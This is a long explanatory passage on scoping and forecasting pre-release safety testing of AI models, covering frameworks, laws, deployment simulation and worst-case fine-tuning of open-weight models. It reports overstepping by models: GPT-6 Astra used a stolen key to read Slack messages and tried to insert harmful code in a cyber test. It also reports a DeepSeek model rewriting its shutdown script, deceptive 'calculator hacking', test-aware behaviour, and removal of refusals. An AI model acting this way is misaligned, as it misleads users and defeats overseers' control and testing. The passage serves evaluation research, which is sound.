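| User groups | Professional programmers, students and people who cannot read code; about 200,000 users in the first three months; English, Spanish and Hindi |
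| Misuses | A five-person criminal group attacks a hospital; a lone novice writes malicious software; thousands of users each collect a few people's personal details |
| Affected people | Patients and customers whose data is in the software; owners of websites Alder visits; volunteers who maintain free software |
| Depth of testing | Help with cyberattacks, 300 hours; hidden instructions on web pages, 200; damage to customers' files, 150; chemical and biological weapons, 100; unsafe code written for beginners, 100; open-ended search for other problems, 100; repeat tests on the final version, 50 |
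| Not assessed | Other languages (no fluent testers); software for medical devices (prohibited by the terms of use, but not blocked); effects on programmers' jobs (no test before release could measure them) |
| Reopen the scope if | Customers gain the ability to fine-tune Alder; Alder can make payments; a new group exceeds 10 percent of users |

A reviewer can now question particular decisions. For example, the terms of use prohibit medical devices, but the company admits that nothing prevents customers from building them, so it should explain why a ban alone is enough. Collecting personal details is listed under misuses but has no testing hours of its own. Either the company expects the open-ended search to cover it, in which case the sheet should say so, or someone forgot it. Such a gap is much easier to deal with if the reviewer finds it on the sheet than if it is found after release.

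The 100 hours of open-ended searching are the easiest to cut because nobody can say in advance what reviewers will find, but they are also the only hours in which reviewers could find a problem that no other row covers.

### What company frameworks commit to

Company safety frameworks give little space to that kind of search. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked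 the results for consistency.

The median overall score was 18 percent. The table gives each company's overall score and its score for identifying risks, the part most relevant to scope.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
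| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four risk domains, usually chosen from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most companies do not explain why they leave out other risks. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe and measurable, but do not show how the excluded risks fail them. Cohere, by contrast, says it excludes nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature.

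Nine companies scored zero on commitments to find previously unknown kinds of risk, and no company scored above 10 percent. Amazon and G42 indicate that expert testing might turn up new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding them. OpenAI went further in an early version of its framework, where it set up a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

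The companies commit to little more after release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that only Meta promises to look for new risks at that stage. Yet they give Cohere the same score as Meta, 50 percent, for describing such a process, although Cohere's deals mostly with security flaws. Nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Meta does not say how often it will hold its exercises.

These figures measure written promises. A company may do more than it promises, and Stelling and colleagues give no credit for work that appears only in model cards or research papers. xAI did less than it promised when it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding and draws on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers at SaferAI. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. The ranking may therefore partly reflect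 SaferAI's own view of good practice. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

The finding about unknown risks is more reliable than the ranking because it depends less on fine judgments, since a framework either describes a way to look for new kinds of risk or doesn't. The companies also can't easily argue that a much better framework is impossible, because one that combined the best-scoring commitment on each criterion would reach 54 percent, three times the median.

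### How narrow should the focus be?

The best argument for a short list is severity. After most software faults, a company can apologize, repair the product and compensate the victims, but it can't do that after an epidemic. If a review has time for only a few deep tests, it makes sense to spend much of that time on harms that could kill thousands of people. At 100 hours or more for each domain, four domains would take at least 400 of Alder's 1,000 hours. Adding ten more would either double the length of the review or make every test shallower.

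A short list is also easier to enforce. If a company promises not to release a model that crosses a defined threshold for help with biological weapons, outsiders can later check whether it kept that promise, which they couldn't do if it had promised to prevent every possible harm. A framework also need not be the whole review. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices, and OpenAI had separate tests for everyday behavior when it released the GPT-4o update.

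However, those separate tests did not cover sycophancy, which shows that other teams may not catch what the framework leaves out. It is also hard to judge the severity of a risk that nobody has looked for. Stelling and colleagues point out that new abilities may bring unanticipated kinds of danger, and a fixed list is least useful when that happens. Limited time does not excuse a company for failing to search for such risks after release, when the deadline has passed and it can learn from real users.

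Some risks are severe enough to justify deeper testing, but reviewers should still search for others. Alder's sheet sets aside 100 hours for chemical and biological weapons and another 100 for problems nobody has named. Another company might divide the time differently, but it would need a very good reason to leave out the open-ended search. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company could begin with something as modest as a regular review of the research literature.

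### What the law requires before release

Several laws now give legal force to safety frameworks that were once voluntary. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in telling developers how to choose the scope of a review. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that could spread widely through society because the model is so capable or widely used. The category covers the most advanced models, and in mid-2025 artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

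The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. A company can decline to sign, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model could pose, so a framework that covered only those four would fall short of the code.

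According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories to the EU's code of practice must go through this process before they release such a model in the EU and again before a significant update. They repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, adds that they must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and protections before placing the model on the market. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to bring models already on sale before August 2, 2025, into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that modify someone else's model can acquire duties of their own.

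California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. The law focuses on single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that result from a short list of causes, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. Neither the flattery in ChatGPT nor the images made with Grok would qualify. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a test, skipping the test would be hard to call a violation, so a developer that fears fines has a reason to write a vaguer framework.

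New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Comparing a company's conduct with its framework may reveal broken commitments, but it will do less to fix a framework whose commitments were inadequate from the start.

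Federal review before release is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order provided for it, and the government drew up a framework under the order in August. The framework reportedly covers closed models with leading cyber capabilities and exempts American open-weight models. CBS reported in September that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check those terms or see which tests it called for. If the reports are right, the framework exempts the models whose developers are least able to correct a mistake after release. It would not help those developers judge whether the scope of their own reviews is adequate.

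## Forecasting behavior in ordinary use

Many safety tests use requests that testers picked because earlier models handled them badly. A failure on such a request shows that the failure is possible, but is a poor guide to how common it will be. In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in response to 21 percent of the prompts. After release, it did so in about 0.06 percent of its replies to ordinary ChatGPT users.

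*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports both figures and describes how OpenAI estimates, before release, the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use. In *deployment simulation*, the developer uses an unreleased model to replay real past conversations and counts how often the model misbehaves.

### Replaying past conversations

The developer starts with recent conversations between users and its current model and removes names and account details. It then picks user messages at random and deletes everything after each one. For example, if someone planned a trip with ChatGPT and then asked how far apart two towns were, and the developer picked that question, it would keep the planning and the question but delete ChatGPT's answer.

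The new model then writes its own answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any important discoveries to the list, finalizes the instructions that another AI model will use to grade the replies, and estimates a rate for each kind of misbehavior. If 30 of 200,000 replies mention a web search that never took place, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

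After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model. It can then see whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate rose or fell as expected, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. A developer that publishes its forecasts beforehand gives outsiders a way to judge its tests.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT's enterprise customers, the API and any conversation with an attached file,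 so the results cover only part of how people use these models.

### How accurate the forecasts were

When the rate of a behavior changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's difficult prompts cover only some of the 20 behaviors, and on those the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

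The last two percentages come from 13 cases. Predictions from the simulation were right in 12 of them, and predictions from the difficult prompts were right in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism prompt, so the results were tied and could not predict a change in either direction. The researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

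According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. The table gives three of the better ones and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

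| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser for sums while appearing to search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

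The "emotional reliance" row counts replies that encourage a user to depend on the model in a harmful way, which is close to the harm OpenAI had failed to test for in GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 gave two and a half times as many of these replies as GPT-5.2, whereas the forecast was for slightly fewer.

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation did better than the baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviors but was no better overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation for those and the baseline for the rest. OpenAI also acknowledges that the method occasionally makes large errors, so a predicted jump may be real or an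 artifact of the simulation.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published accuracy figures use the second set. The first set, the only one made entirely in advance, was not clearly more accurate than either the simple guess or the difficult prompts.

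To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' messages were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, a difference they have since corrected.

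OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the same check, with GPT-5.5 replaying its own conversations, gave a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with results after release. A developer that improves its method before every release may never learn how accurate any version was. It could avoid this by keeping the old version of the method until it has checked the forecasts made with it.

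The GPT-5.6 card also reports that, before release, the simulation predicted a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar. At 0.07 percent, 100 million replies would include 70,000 such cases, so a reviewer would want to see that bar as a number. The forecast describes the model without the filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company expects lower rates in the actual product for this reason.

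### The calculator hacking case

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model used its web browser to do a sum and then behaved as though it had searched for information. Users who believe that ChatGPT looked up an answer may trust that answer too much. In a December 2025 post that Jayjader quotes on an online forum, OpenAI traced the fault to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI also wrote that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release.

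Calculator hacking is the best example of what the audit can do. The old conversations came from GPT-5, before the fault existed, but it appeared when GPT-5.1 answered the same users. Williams and colleagues conclude, in hindsight, that the audit would have caught it before release. However, it is the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases, and one fairly common fault is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rarer or subtler one.

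The researchers audited GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times.

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been 11.0, about a third of the real rate. OpenAI already knew about the fault and had a grader for it, but a reader of the forecast would have thought the fault was almost gone.

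### When a model recognizes a test

If a model recognizes a test, it may behave better than it will with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize by showing complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. In most of those misclassified conversations, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The clues that a record came from a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

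The copy saw the whole record and was asked directly, so these figures do not show that GPT-5.2 was thinking about tests while it worked. The researchers looked for evidence of that in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was under evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

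In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. Suppose a model cheats on 10 percent of tasks when it thinks they are real and on 1 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it will cheat on 1.9 percent of test tasks, about a fifth of the rate in real use.

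Deployment simulation reduces this problem because the messages come from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real ones. More capable models may notice more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate in the original records was 0.76 percent, though those records came from several different models.

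To check whether this awareness explained Astra's good results, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced it. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for severe misbehavior than Sol. But this check excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicions, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Apollo Research, which found awareness in 41 percent or more of its Astra samples, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its short tests were not substantial evidence either way.

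Making a test more realistic does not necessarily change its results. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program gave an automated tester the instructions, tools and code from real products. This raised the share of its tests that passed as real from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent, but the tested models cheated about as often as before.

### Imitating a coding agent's tools

Past conversations with coding agents are harder to replay than those with chatbots, because an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and running programs that have since changed. The developer also can't safely connect an untested model to live systems, where it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

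OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, the second model generates a plausible result. Williams and colleagues gave it four aids: the record of the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network access. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared each real session with its simulated counterpart and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards report a figure of about 42 percent with a newer judge.

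In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and its monitoring of employees' use later showed an increase of similar size. This is useful evidence that the method works for coding agents, but the forecast was easier than most because some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Without permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because its customers do different work.

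### Public conversations for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have no access to a developer's private conversations, and a company releasing its first product has no past conversations to replay. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed that researchers could publish their conversations without their names.

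Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. An outsider could therefore have found that fault without OpenAI's data.

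Some of the forecasts were poor, which the averages do not show. Ninety-five percent of Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, but that range includes a forecast of 10 cases when the real number is 110. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

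Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, so outsiders don't need it for many behaviors. The chain of thought mattered most for judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of them are in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. An OpenAI model did the grading, and the researchers say it may have favored OpenAI's models. They also can't tell whether the rankings agree because WildChat results indicate something about serious misbehavior or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

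WildChat would give a reviewer a rough first estimate for a chatbot like Larch, the invented writing assistant. It would be of little use for Alder, whose main risks come from editing files and reading web pages.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure. If a model fails on average once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million contains no failures is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90 percent, which leaves the developer about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. A 95 percent chance would require about 30 million conversations.

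A sample without failures puts a limit on how common they can be. If the true rate were 3 per million, a sample of 1 million conversations would contain no failures only about 5 percent of the time, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per million. A service with 500 million conversations a week could still have up to 3,000 failures every two weeks. In general, the limit is about three divided by the size of the sample, so with 100,000 WildChat conversations it is 3 per 100,000.

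The calculation assumes that the sample resembles future use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 per million, or 6,000 in a billion. The acceptable number depends on the harm, since 3,000 bad replies across a billion conversations would hardly matter if they were only rude, but would matter if they encouraged someone to attempt suicide.

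OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate it could practically detect in its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A developer can detect rarer failures by sampling mostly from conversations where they are likely. Suppose a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only when people ask about medication, and 1 percent of conversations are about medication. The failure then occurs once in 100,000 medication conversations, so a sample of 1 million of them should contain about ten failures. The developer divides the rate in that sample by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. This method works only if the developer correctly guesses where the failure occurs.

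*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes extrapolating risk from a limited set of test requests. For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular harmful behavior, even if it usually doesn't. They found that the highest probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows, so they could forecast the risk for orders of magnitude more requests than they had tested. The developer still has to specify the harmful behavior first, so the method cannot discover new kinds of failure.

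### Uses missing from past conversations

A larger sample of past conversations doesn't show how a model will behave when users try something new. If Alder's developer replayed conversations from an older assistant that could not browse the web, it would find no pages with hidden instructions, however many conversations it used. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models and should not be taken as reassurance about a sudden change in what a model can do or which tools it has.

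*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when the company gave some staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in real use. The first users had access before the new tests existed, but they were a limited group inside the company.

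Harms that take weeks to develop, such as dependence on a companion app, are also difficult to forecast, because the new model writes only one reply, which continues a conversation with the old model. In early experiments, OpenAI tried several replies in a row and saw no noticeable improvement in its estimates, but those estimates covered only how often single replies contain misbehavior.

The developer of an open-weight model receives no conversations from the copies other people run, so it has none to replay and cannot check its forecasts after release. It could use the public WildChat dataset or conversations from a hosted version, but neither would show what people do with altered copies.

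### Why stress tests are still needed

An attacker can repeatedly cause a failure that ordinary users rarely see. If one strange wording in 10 million makes a model explain how to build a weapon, an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others. The low average rate therefore gives almost no information about the danger. The developer needs *stress tests*, in which skilled people or other AI models deliberately try to make the model fail.

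Rates measured in ordinary use can miss misbehavior that appears only under unusual pressure. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra very hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In OpenAI's replay of ordinary coding tasks, Astra received a severe flag about once in 1,600 tasks. A developer that had only this rate would have had no reason to look for the problem. Astra often suspected that the institute's setting was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

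Alder's company would therefore use stress tests to check whether Alder helps with cyberattacks or follows instructions hidden on web pages, because someone may be trying to cause either failure. If the company has suitable records from an earlier product, it could use deployment simulation to estimate how often Alder will damage customers' files or write unsafe code for beginners. Those failures can happen without an attacker, and their total harm depends largely on how often they occur.

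## Testing what others could do with downloadable weights

Ordinary tests of a finished open-weight model show how that version behaves, but anyone who downloads the weights can make a different version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the results as a lower bound on the model's worst behavior, which may be far more dangerous than the tests suggest. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

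People who download a model's weights don't get the provider's filters, and they can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights but can't make anyone use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

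Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of user, from ordinary people who run whatever they download to groups with the money and computing power of a developer. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove a model's refusals, because a skilled team can remove them and publish the result for others to download. A developer that worries mainly about amateurs therefore still has to test what experts could do.

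### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it ran a *worst-case fine-tuning test*. In such a test, a developer fine-tunes its own model as a capable attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They focused on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two sizes.

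The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could give an existing one much more training. To simulate this attacker, they used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

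The team began by training gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's safety framework also covers, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and they doubted fine-tuning would change that.

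The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If gpt-oss scored below o3 even after fine-tuning, that would be evidence that it was below the threshold too. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, so that unwillingness to answer would not lower its score.

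### Results in biology

The team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it biology questions and exercises from public and internal collections. A novice would not have had the expertise to assemble some of this material. The team then measured the result with four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is seldom written down | 80% | One point above o3; comparable to Kimi K2 |
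| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; no clear difference from the three open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using procedures that are not online | Set by 12 PhD biologists | Below o3; clearly above the three open models |

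Testing the released model can be very misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the fine-tuned version beat the experts.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities that open-weight models already offered. Most of the tests use harmless questions in place of dangerous work, so they measure knowledge and reasoning that an attacker would need, but not whether an attacker would succeed.

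### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. It held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on those rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0 percent unless it received hints.

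Fine-tuning helped so little partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals didn't improve its results. The browser didn't help much either. The model made no attempt to browse 74 percent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, which are general weaknesses rather than ones specific to cybersecurity.

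Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points. If the model were instead allowed to keep trying, Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

All these models scored zero on the simulated networks. This shows that none of them could carry out a complete attack in 2025, but not which came closest or how much improvement would be enough. The training data also included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which a serious attacker would want the model to find.

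### Comparing gpt-oss with unmodified rivals

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the rivals. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, which may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead where it was ahead. For example, if a fine-tuned model scores 60 on a test and an unmodified rival scores 55, the new model seems to add 5 points, but it adds nothing if the same training would have raised the rival to 62. Where an unmodified rival matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI could be fairly confident that an attacker already had something as good. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three rivals even before the extra training, so the unequal treatment can't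 fully explain its lead there.

This bias affects only the comparison with other open-weight models. If the team failed to bring out everything gpt-oss could do, it underestimated the model's own danger, regardless of how it treated the other models. Wallace and colleagues think this is possible because their training sets were small and their tools were simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

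Newer models have since overtaken those in the comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study but after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio's tests did not include them. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, later released Kimi K2.5. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. OpenAI has gone from o3 to GPT-6 Astra and its successors. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025, but a developer releasing a stronger model now can't rely on it. Even the result for gpt-oss could become outdated, because people can connect the same weights to better tools than OpenAI used.

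### Testing without the provider's safeguards

A check that takes fewer resources is to test the model without the filters and other protections on the provider's servers. According to NVIDIA's page for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, all of the model's safety testing took place without safety filters. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has adopted a similar rule for models whose weights it plans to publish. The company will test them without server-side protections in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

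A provider's protections can make a large difference to test results. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the protections and 12 percent of the time with them. A reviewer who saw only the second figure would underestimate the rate for people running the downloaded model by more than two thirds.

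This check leaves the trained refusals in place, so gpt-oss would have scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, and a reader might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers. The check also misses any skill an attacker could add through further training. It is better suited to harms that can occur without an attacker, because ordinary users are likely to run the model much as they downloaded it.

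Thinking Machines went further with Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fine-tuned versions were no more capable in these areas than existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines describes the study as an attempt to bring out worst-case capabilities, but does not report training Inkling to be better at dangerous tasks, something OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

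That omission may matter less than it seems, because most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser. A test that did both would have found much of the danger at lower cost. But nobody can know whether the same is true of a new model without trying the additional training at least once.

| What the tester runs | What the test can show | What it misses |
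|---|---|---|
| The hosted product, with filters | What customers of the hosted version will encounter | Anything a downloader can remove or change |
| The model without filters | What an ordinary downloader will encounter | Abilities hidden by refusals |
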